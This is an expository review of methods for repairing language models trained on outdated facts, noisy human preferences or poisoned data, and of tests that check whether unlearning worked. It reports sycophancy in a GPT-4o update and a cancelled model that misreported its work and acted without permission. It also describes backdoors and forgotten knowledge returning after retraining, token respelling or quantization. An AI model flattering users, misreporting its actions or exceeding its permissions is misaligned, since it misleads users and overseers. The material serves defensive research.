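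Facts keep changing, so a developer may have to repair the same model repeatedly. *FIT to Forget* (2026) measured the effect of up to 300 successive removal requests on Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent lowered its MMLU score to 27.0%, compared with 47.3% for a reference model, and the model could no longer solve any arithmetic word problems. Adding ordinary training on retained data kept the score at 41.0%, which is still a considerable loss for a model that will need more updates.

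### Leaving the weights alone

Another option is to leave the old knowledge in the model and correct its output. Wang and colleagues tested this with a program called ReplaceAPI, which checks each completion against a list of outdated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the name and everything after it, inserts the new name and has the model finish the line. This fixed 85% to 99.6% of outdated calls in six open models. Some failures occurred because the model extended the new name. For example, after the program inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model added `_meta_graph_def`, which made the name of a function that doesn't exist.

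Lin and colleagues compared this with editing. The table gives averages over their three models.

| Measure | ReplaceAPI | AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|
| New function, on the edited prompts | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| New function, on different programs | 97.1% | 78.0% |
| Whole line matches the author's, on the edited prompts | 19.3% | 81.8% |
| Whole line matches the author's, on different programs | 19.9% | 16.3% |
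| Seconds per completion | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is the better choice when a function's parameters have changed as well as its name, because the model learns how to use the new function. The fourth row gives little support for this. The edited model matched whole lines much more often on the prompts it had trained on, but did slightly worse on different programs than the rewriting program, ReplaceAPI. However, ReplaceAPI needs an up-to-date list of replacements, makes users wait for the whole completion before any of it appears, and can't be used on a closed model, because the developer has to interrupt the model as it writes.

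Another option is to put the new information in the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a comment to the code that named the old function and its replacement, then asked the model to try again. GPT-3.5 switched to the new function 97.2% of the time, but the smallest model did so only 25.7% of the time. But even for GPT-3.5, only 20.5% of the corrected lines matched what the code's author had written.

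Retrieval looks up current documentation or news and adds it to the prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend it for outdated functions but did not test it. It can supply examples of how to use a function as well as its name, and it can cover changes made the same day. However, every question requires a search and a longer prompt, and the model may still give the old answer if the search finds nothing or returns an old page.

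Filters intercept questions instead of changing the model's weights. *CURaTE* turns each question that the model shouldn't answer into a vector and compares every new prompt with the stored vectors. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets a refusal. The comparison is trained on paraphrases, which should match, and on similar-looking questions with a different meaning, which should not. A new unlearning request takes effect at once. But a refusal doesn't help someone who wants the current answer, and the model can still give the old one when the filter misses a prompt.

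A system could store the new answer beside each intercepted question. GRACE, an editing method in Lin and colleagues' comparison, does something similar inside the network, replacing a layer's output when the input matches a stored entry. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it wrote the new function for 97.8% of the edited prompts but for only 6.3% of reworded versions, about the same as before the edit. A version with better matching reached 88.3% on reworded prompts and 47.6% on different programs.

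*Co-LMLM* (2026) avoids the problem at the design stage. It trains a language model to look up facts in an external memory while it writes, so that the weights hold less factual knowledge. To make the model forget the invented authors in *TOFU*, the researchers deleted their entries from the memory. The model was then statistically indistinguishable from one that had never seen those authors, and its other abilities remained intact. Replacing an entry should update a fact just as easily, and a memory could keep both the old and the new answer with their dates. However, developers have to train a model to work this way from the start, because they can't add the ability to an existing model by editing its weights.

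## Repairing models tuned on bad human preferences

A model tuned on bad preference data can usually still write the better answer, but the tuning has made a worse one more likely. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may still criticize an essay honestly if they insist. To repair it, a developer has to change the relative probabilities of answers the model can already write, whereas repairing an outdated fact usually means teaching the model something new.

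### From comparisons to behaviour

A comparison consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, which most preference tuning relies on, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$\Pr[y_w \succ y_l] = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

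A reward gap Δ of zero between two answers means people are evenly split, and a gap of 2.20 means 90% choose the first. Training the reward model to minimise the loss −log σ(Δ) widens the gap in favour of the answers annotators chose.

The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to π_ref, a copy from before preference tuning:

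$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and the reward gap between two answers is 2.20, tuning multiplies the ratio of the higher-reward answer's probability to the other's by nine.

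Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It turns this relationship around and calculates the reward gap from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\Delta = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The developer puts this gap into the same loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

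### Why both models need repair

When a chatbot is tuned with a separate reward model, an error in the human comparisons affects the weights of both models. If a developer finds that the reward model scores flattery too highly and corrects only that model, the chatbot will keep flattering, because it no longer uses the reward model after training. If the developer repairs only the chatbot, the next round of tuning with the reward model will bring the flattery back.

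Pan and colleagues point out that policy training can also enlarge the error. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are flattering before tuning, and the reward model gives those answers one point too many. With β = 0.2, tuning multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the share of flattering answers rises to about 60%.

With DPO, the error is only in the language model, because DPO has no small reward model to inspect or retrain first. A developer could still run the DPO loss in reverse on the bad comparisons, much as negative preference optimization does with forget-set text.

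### What random mistakes do to the reward

Suppose every label in the preference data has the same probability η of being the wrong way round. If a share *p* of people truly prefer an answer, the share that appears in the data is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

With η = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Strong preferences lose the most:

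| True preference | Observed preference | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer keeps the higher reward, but the policy learns a weaker preference for it. If two answers were equally likely before tuning and β is 1, the better one ends up with 74% of their combined probability instead of 90%.

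A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the distortion by solving the equation for *p*:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - \eta}{1-2\eta}$$

Here that gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the true value.

But real mistakes cluster on hard prompts. Suppose the flip rate is 60% on the hard fifth of the comparisons and 10% on the rest, which still averages 20%. A true preference of 90% then appears as 82% on the easy prompts and 42% on the hard ones. The formula with η = 0.2 turns these into 103%, which is impossible, and 37%, which still favours the worse answer.

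### Training losses that allow for mistakes

One way around this problem is to change how the reward model trains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flips into the loss. They can't correct the finished reward model instead, because the correction applies to the gap between two answers, whereas policy training scores one answer at a time. With *a* = η/(1 − η), their loss is

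$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

If *a* is zero, this is the ordinary loss. The same formula works for DPO, with the gap calculated from the language model's probabilities.

The difference is largest for labels that contradict what the model has already learned. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the labelled answer when η is 0.2. A negative gap means the model prefers the other answer.

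| Current reward gap | Push, ordinary loss | Push, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The ordinary loss gives the most weight to the labels that disagree most with the model's predictions, so the model eventually memorizes them. The unbiased loss gives these labels almost no weight, which is a drawback when the label is correct and the model has already learned a mistake.

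Developers rarely know the flip rate, so Wang and colleagues treat *a* as a setting to tune. They prove that if everyone would prefer the same answer in each comparison without the noise, guessing too high does no harm. Under the same assumption, a single value is enough for uneven mistakes, provided it is at least as high as the flip rate on the worst prompts. When people really disagree, guessing too high treats the minority as mistaken. For example, if the true preference is 90%, η is 0.2 and the developer sets *a* to 0.4, the loss drives the reward gap up without limit, as if the preference were unanimous. No setting helps on prompts where more than half the labels are wrong.

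Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random in two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, which already contained some mistakes. The table shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred answers from the tuned Llama-3.2-3B to those from the same model before preference tuning.

| Data and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
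| Conversations, unbiased DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, unbiased DPO | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Results with the unbiased loss barely dropped when 20% of the preference labels were flipped. With 40% flipped on the summary task, an older method called Dr. DPO did better, with 82.9%. The added flips were uniform, which is the case the formula handles best. The gain without added flips is more encouraging for ordinary use, because the mistakes in that data came from real annotators.

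### Mistakes that vary from example to example

Pan and colleagues' method from May 2026 compares each label with the labels of similar examples. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here the collections are the labelled answers and the reward model's predictions. The difference between a label and a prediction is larger if their texts differ in meaning or their ratings differ.

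Ordinary optimal transport must match every example, including those with wrong labels. Pan and colleagues match only a fixed share and leave out the examples that are hardest to match, so these don't affect that training step. If an answer has a low rating but the model rates most similar answers highly, its label will probably stay unmatched. The best share to match was roughly 1 minus the error rate, so a developer still needs to estimate that rate.

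The method assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by planting wrong labels that agree with each other.

Pan and colleagues' later method, CleanRM, published in October 2026, adds a small set of carefully checked labels. In the experiments this set was 5% of the training data. A small network estimates two error rates for every example: μ, the probability that annotators mark a good answer as bad, and ν, the probability that they mark a bad one as good. It learns these rates by making the corrected labels resemble the checked ones on similar text. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For an answer with the label "good", the loss is

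$$\tilde{\ell}(\text{good}) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(\text{good}) - \mu\,\ell(\text{bad})}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If the estimated rates are right, the errors cancel out on average and the reward model learns what it would have learned from clean labels.

The table gives the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained, in tests where the error rate varied between examples. A negative share means the model did worse than always guessing the average.

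| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −19% | 38% | 65% |
| Corrected with one error rate for all examples | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| Optimal transport, no checked labels | 29% | 46% | 77% |
| CleanRM | 34% | 48% | 80% |

The second row confirms that a single flip rate corrects only part of the damage. Checked labels helped more when the data contained more errors, and about 60% of the checked set gave nearly all the benefit.

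Better reward models also produced safer language models. Pan and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B with each reward model and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its safety score was 0.665 with the ordinary reward model and 0.794 with CleanRM's. But the researchers generated the errors with another reward model, so real annotators may make different ones. CleanRM also works only on ratings of single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to comparisons for later work.

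### Removing suspicious comparisons before training

SAFER, a method from Shi and colleagues, uses a reward model's internal activity to find harmful comparisons. Shi and colleagues first train the reward model on all the comparisons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the reward model's activity into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as discriminatory content.

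To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compare how strongly each one responds to preferred and rejected answers. If these totals are *h*⁺ and *h*⁻, and *C* is the average of their sum over all features, the contrast is

$$s = \frac{h^{+}-h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}+C}$$

The constant stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how closely the features with the strongest contrast related to safety, and gave 32 of them the top rating. A comparison scores highly if its preferred answer activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe" ones less, than its rejected answer does.

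Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models on the rest. Removing 4%, or about 4,100 comparisons, worked best. Safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion weights and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion, and accuracy on ordinary conversation rose slightly. Removing 10% gave smaller gains. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering throws out rare borderline cases that help the reward model generalize.

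These gains are not much larger than the random variation between training runs. In the same experiments, flipping 0.5% of the labels at random, which should slightly harm the model, raised the smaller model's safety accuracy to 93.2%. SAFER also depends on a reward model trained on the suspect data, so it should work less well if most of the safety comparisons are wrong.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its comparisons

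All of these methods take effect while the reward model trains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the bad answers of a language model that has already finished preference tuning. The researchers had the tuned model answer 500 reserved prompts and scored the answers with a separate reward model. They set a cut-off score after judging 50 answers by hand, and between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it and were marked unsatisfactory.

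The next step explains why the model's own reward model scored those answers highly. The last layer of a reward model adds up a list of features, φ(*x*, *y*), with fixed weights. Each comparison then corresponds to the difference between the features of its two answers. The algorithm starts with the comparison whose difference is closest to the features of the bad answer and adds more, one at a time, until a weighted average reproduces those features:

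$$\phi(x_{\text{bad}}, y_{\text{bad}}) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big], \qquad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If no weighted average gives an exact match, the algorithm aims for the closest one. The bad answer's score then equals the same weighted average of the reward gaps that the model learned from the comparisons. In the experiments, the algorithm traced each bad answer to about seven comparisons on average.

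In one example, a user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the model recommended leggings or high-rise jeans. The algorithm traced this to a comparison where someone asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the preferred answer suggested leggings. That label is correct for that question, but the reward model applied it to an interview. Deleting it could make the model worse at answering questions about casual clothes.

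Liu and colleagues therefore repair the two models differently. In the reward model, they use gradient ascent on the traced comparisons, which shrinks the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Because the gradient ascent objective is unbounded, the reward model may end up reversing the preference. They expect the altered reward model to be worse on other prompts, so they use it to train the language model only on the prompts with unsatisfactory answers. A KL penalty keeps the answers to other prompts close to the originals.

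On new test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' answers to those of the models before reinforcement learning in 73% to 80% of cases. It had preferred the unrepaired models' answers in 67% to 71% of cases. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answer to the unrepaired model's on the 500 reserved prompts, for models trained with the common reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

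| Model and task | Unsatisfactory prompts | All prompts | Unsatisfactory prompts, no KL penalty | All prompts, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, conversation | 79.1% | 70.8% | 84.1% | 39.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, conversation | 76.4% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 45.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 75.8% | 69.1% | 89.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 80.4% | 74.1% | 92.2% | 40.9% |

Without the penalty, the repair improved the bad answers even more but made the model worse overall.

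Liu and colleagues argue that their method takes much less computation than retraining because it unlearns only 2.2% to 2.4% of the comparisons and fine-tunes the language model on about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning used. But they did not retrain a model without the traced comparisons, so nobody knows which approach gives better answers. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed for tracing, which involves a table with an entry for every pair of comparisons, or about 2 billion entries for 44,800 comparisons. Nor did they test unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on prompts the model had answered badly.

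### When prevention beats removal

If the mistakes are numerous and scattered, training with a method that tolerates them is better than unlearning. A 20% error rate in 44,800 comparisons means about 9,000 wrong labels, and Liu and colleagues traced at most 1,073 comparisons. A forget set of that size would miss most of the errors, but a noise-tolerant loss doesn't need a list of them.

Preventive methods can also be useful after the fault has appeared. A developer who still has the comparisons and a copy of the model from before preference tuning can train a new reward model with a better loss and repeat the policy training. This repairs both the reward model and the policy without the side effects of gradient ascent. Xiao and Aranguri took this approach with OLMo 2, removing suspicious preference pairs and retraining.

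Unlearning bad preferences after tuning suits narrower cases. The human comparisons may be generally correct but misleading on a few prompts, as in the leggings example, or the developer may no longer have the earlier copy of the model.

Most of these methods fail when the annotators agree on the wrong thing. If users consistently reward flattery, similar examples have matching labels, and the errors can't be modelled as correct labels flipped at a rate below one half. CleanRM could correct the pattern only if the people who check its small set of labels mark flattery down.

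### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of such a failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

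Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.93 to 0.45. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. No score has changed and no label is wrong, so there is nothing obvious to put in a forget set. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

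OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

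OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing which ratings or which change had caused the fault, and it was still investigating when it published its account on 2 May. The rollback presumably also removed whatever the update had improved. It did not change the training process, so the company still had to change how it uses feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term reactions and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

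### Later cases

No laboratory has publicly reported repairing a preference fault by unlearning. In a later case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures far too often after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced this to the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the cause and relied on new training instead of unlearning.

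The habit also spread to answers given without the personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. The training data can therefore contain the fault too, and a developer who repairs only the reward model and the language model may reintroduce it with the next dataset.

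OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the repair. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction telling it to avoid mentioning creatures. Shrivastava's *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* reports that users of the coding tool Codex who want the goblins back can run a command that removes the instruction. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which is still in GPT-5.5's weights.

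In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The published account does not trace these faults to preference data, so the case is better evidence of how a company handles a bad model than of what caused the faults.

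## Testing whether the removal worked

Unlike an added instruction, unlearning changes the model's weights, but it may change them only enough to hide the fault. A developer can check for this with a series of tests, starting with the quickest. Any of them can expose a failure, but no single test can prove that the bad data's influence is gone.

### Answers on the forget set

The first step is to test the repaired model on the bad examples. If it still gives the attacker's label or the false claim, the repair has failed. A high error on these examples is harder to interpret, because the right amount of error depends on what the forget set contains. A model retrained without some randomly chosen photographs usually still recognizes them. But if the forget set holds every photograph of one category, the retrained model will get them all wrong, as Pawelczyk and colleagues point out.

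The repaired model should therefore make about as many errors as a retrained model, not as many as possible. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for making models that read both images and text forget real things learned in pre-training, such as faces and landmarks. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on classification questions that the unlearning methods had not trained on.

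| Method | To forget, shown in an image | To forget, named in text | To keep, shown in an image | To keep, named in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.8% | 65.9% | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Gradient difference | 4.3% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| Representation misdirection | 4.5% | 74.1% | 65.7% | 75.9% |

Gradient ascent lowered all four scores by 10 to 14 points, so it damaged the model without targeting what it was meant to remove. Representation misdirection made the model fail when a landmark appeared in a photograph, but hardly affected its answers when the question named the landmark. Gradient difference worked in both cases, but made the model considerably worse at recognizing images it should still recognize. Its score of 0.0% is also suspicious, because a model never trained on these things would sometimes guess correctly.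 This one has probably learned to avoid the right answers.

Developers should test removal on examples that were not used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues found that scores on the unlearning data can make both forgetting and retention look better than they are. This overestimate was larger for images than for text, because photos of the same tower look different from different angles. The ranking of methods also depended on their settings. Representation misdirection clearly beat KL minimization at one learning rate but did worse at a rate five times higher.

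The test also needs questions about subjects close to the forgotten one. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually check remaining knowledge on distant subjects, so a model can keep a high MMLU score while losing facts related to the ones it was meant to forget. After removing a false claim about one vaccine, for example, a developer should also test the model on other vaccines.

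A model that passes these tests has stopped giving the bad answer to the kinds of prompts tested, but it may still give that answer in other circumstances.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a certain example was in its training data. The basic version relies on the fact that models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. The tester chooses a threshold τ and classifies an example *z* as a training example if

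$$\ell(\theta; z) \le \tau$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000 forget-set examples and 1,000 similar ones that were not in the model's training data. The developer sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags ten of the second group as training data, a false positive rate of 1%. If unlearning worked perfectly, the same threshold should flag about ten of the forget-set examples. If it flags 100, the model still responds to many of them as it would to training data.

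Pawelczyk and colleagues applied the basic test to eight unlearning methods, and most appeared to have removed the data. A more sensitive test found traces of it in every case. The basic test misses these traces partly because only a few training examples have a loss low enough to stand out, even before unlearning.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains how average results can hide a failed removal. Models memorize some examples much more strongly than others, but most evaluations remove randomly chosen examples and report an average. If a model strongly memorized only ten of 1,000 examples, the average can look good even when the removal failed for those ten. Stronger versions of the test evaluate each example separately, but they may require training hundreds of comparison models.

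Passing a test on the forget set is even weaker evidence of removal for bad data than for private data. A repaired model should have a high loss on a cat photograph labelled "chair", but so will a model that answers at random, and both will pass. A backdoored model may also pass on the 100 tampered photographs in the forget set even though the white patch still triggers the backdoor in other images.

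### The Gaussian-noise audit

Pawelczyk and colleagues' more sensitive test works by planting a harmless signal in the training data and looking for it after unlearning. It has four steps:

1. Pick some training images at random, add Gaussian noise to them (random numbers from a bell curve) and keep a record of the noise. The labels stay the same.
2. Train the model on the data with the noisy images included.
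3. Run the unlearning algorithm with the noisy images as the forget set.
4. Test whether the model's gradients still correlate with the recorded noise.

The gradients in the last step are not the ones used in training, which describe how the loss depends on the weights. They describe how the loss would change if each pixel of the original, noise-free image became slightly brighter. If *g* is this gradient, ξ the noise once added to the image and *s* the standard deviation of the noise, the statistic for one image is

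$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

For example, suppose a two-pixel image has *g* = (3, 4), ξ = (0.5, −0.25) and *s* = 0.5. Then *g* · ξ is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, the length of *g* is 5, and *I* is 0.5/(0.5 × 5) = 0.2.

If the model has never trained on the noise, *g* is independent of ξ, and positive and negative products tend to cancel out. Over many images, *I* then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the noise makes *g* slightly dependent on ξ, which shifts the mean away from 0.

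In one experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise to 750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then tried to remove the noise's influence by fine-tuning on the retain set with a little randomness added to each update. The table gives the size of the shift. The last column is the share of images flagged at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of images with unrelated noise.

| Noise and model | Shift of the mean | Share flagged |
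|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise that the model never saw | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Planted noise, before unlearning | 0.35 | 2.4% |
| Planted noise, after unlearning | 0.23 | 1.8% |

You can tell almost nothing from a single image, because the flagged share is small in every row. But the average over 750 images has a standard error of 1/√750, or about 0.04, so a shift of 0.23 is about six standard errors from zero. Unlearning had removed only a third of the signal.

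None of the eight methods completely removed the planted noise from both the image classifier and GPT-2. The audit took about half a minute for the image classifier. Noise can't be added to words, so for text Pawelczyk and colleagues added it to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

The audit's noise must be in the data before training. A developer who discovers bad data after training can still test the removal algorithm on a smaller model trained with planted noise, but this does not test the repaired model itself. Passing the audit also does not guarantee that the algorithm would remove a backdoor. Random noise differs from image to image, so the audit measures how well an algorithm removes individual examples, not a pattern they share. Three methods reduced the planted noise in GPT-2, but all three failed against poison aimed at particular inputs.

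### Follow-up questions

A developer can test a chatbot further just by continuing the conversation. *Behemoth* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered apparently forgotten knowledge by translating the question into another language. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning often only suppresses an answer in the last layer.

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, applied unlearning to hazardous biology knowledge in two open models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. After each first answer, they either told the model if it was wrong or just asked it to reconsider. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. NPO here includes a retain term.

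| Model | First answer correct | Correct after being told of errors | Correct after being asked to reconsider | Wrong answers changed when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 72.0% | 48.0% | 90.3% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 70.9% | 52.8% | 99.9% |
| Representation misdirection | 26.9% | 31.9% | 26.8% | 17.6% |

With four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right on the first try. If it is told when an answer was wrong and guesses again among the other three, it gets a third of the remaining 75% right, for a total of 50%. Models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO did much better than that, so they still had some of the knowledge. Asking them to reconsider, without saying whether the answer was right, roughly doubled their scores.

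The model treated with representation misdirection looks more robust, but it kept more than four fifths of its wrong answers even when told they were wrong. Pan and Wang consider this a loss of responsiveness rather than evidence of removal. But when they excluded its first answer and made it choose again, it was right 36.8% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the knowledge was at least hard to reach through conversation. Stronger unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO also reduced recovery and made the models less likely to change their answers.

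Earlier conversation can have a similar effect. On the Llama models, a few turns on an unrelated subject brought back some of the forgotten answers. A developer who has removed a false claim should therefore repeat the test questions late in a conversation and ask the model whether it is sure. Pan and Wang studied true facts that the models learned in pre-training, so results for false claims could differ.

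### Other token spellings

Software could divide most sentences into tokens in many ways, but it normally chooses the same division every time, and developers test a repair only on that one. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) gave edited and unlearned models the same text divided differently. Across five models and six methods, 38.6% of the alternative divisions brought back the answer from before the change.

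These results mainly concern methods that locate a fact in a few layers and change only those layers, as many model-editing methods for outdated facts do. An alternative division can send the question through parts of the network that the edit did not change. Fine-tuning held up better but had 5.2 times as much effect on related facts. Adding the successful divisions to the edit also made it more robust but did more damage to related facts.

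The weakness matters most for models that people can download, since anyone who runs a model can choose how to divide text into tokens. A company that serves its model online can enforce the normal division. In both cases, passing this test shows that an edit works for more than one form of the question, but not that the old fact is gone.

### Compression to fewer bits

Developers often store a model's weights with less precision to save memory. In four-bit compression, each weight takes one of 16 values. If a developer tests the removal only on the full-precision model and then releases the compressed one, the released model is untested.

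Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning objective included a term to protect other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That average rose to 83% after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression made much less difference.

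Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, similarly report that compression can bring back up to 80% or more of the forgotten knowledge, and measured why. Compression to *N* bits divides the range of the weights into equal steps of size

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

and gives all weights within a step the same value. In their 7-billion-weight Llama model, a four-bit step was about 0.27, while gradient difference had changed the weights by an average of only 0.00003. A weight that moves from 0.30000 to 0.30003 almost certainly stays within the same step, so compression erases the change. More than 99.9% of the weights had the same compressed value before and after unlearning.

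Their results on news articles also show that the forget-set score can be misleading. Each column gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the model's output matches the reference text.

| Model | Forget set, word for word | Forget set, factual questions | Retain set, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, 16 bits | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| Before unlearning, 4 bits | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
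| Gradient difference, 16 bits | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient difference, 4 bits | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

At full precision, the model no longer repeated the articles, but it could also hardly answer questions about the retain set. Compressing the model reversed both changes.

A natural remedy is to make larger changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Mishra and Mehreen added a loss term that pushes the model's outputs further from the original ones, but it made little difference on the news articles. The best of their compressed models still scored 24.2 on word-for-word recall, compared with 24.4 without it.

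Passing this test shows that the repair survives one form of compression, but not whether it would survive further training.

### Brief retraining

The most demanding test is to retrain the repaired model briefly and see whether the fault returns. If the bad data no longer influences the model, it should relearn the fault no faster than a model that never had it.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers that five defences had apparently cleaned of backdoors. The retraining took five passes over 1,000 images, which included less than 1% of the original poisoned images. Attack success rose again for all five defences, to about 82% and 85% on average for two of the leading ones. It stayed low in a model that had never been poisoned, so the few poisoned images were not enough to create the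 backdoor on their own.

The attack success rate also stayed low after further training in models repaired with real triggered images and their correct labels. This repair requires the exact trigger, but it moved the weights further from the backdoored model than the other defences did. Those defences left the weights close enough to the backdoored model that a little training brought the backdoor back.

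Retraining tests are harder to interpret when the removed content is factual, because the new data may teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the result also depends on format, since models relearn from fewer examples if these are formatted like the ones used for unlearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on harmless data can revive forgotten content even when the data contains none of it. A developer who plans to keep fine-tuning a repaired model should repeat the tests afterwards.

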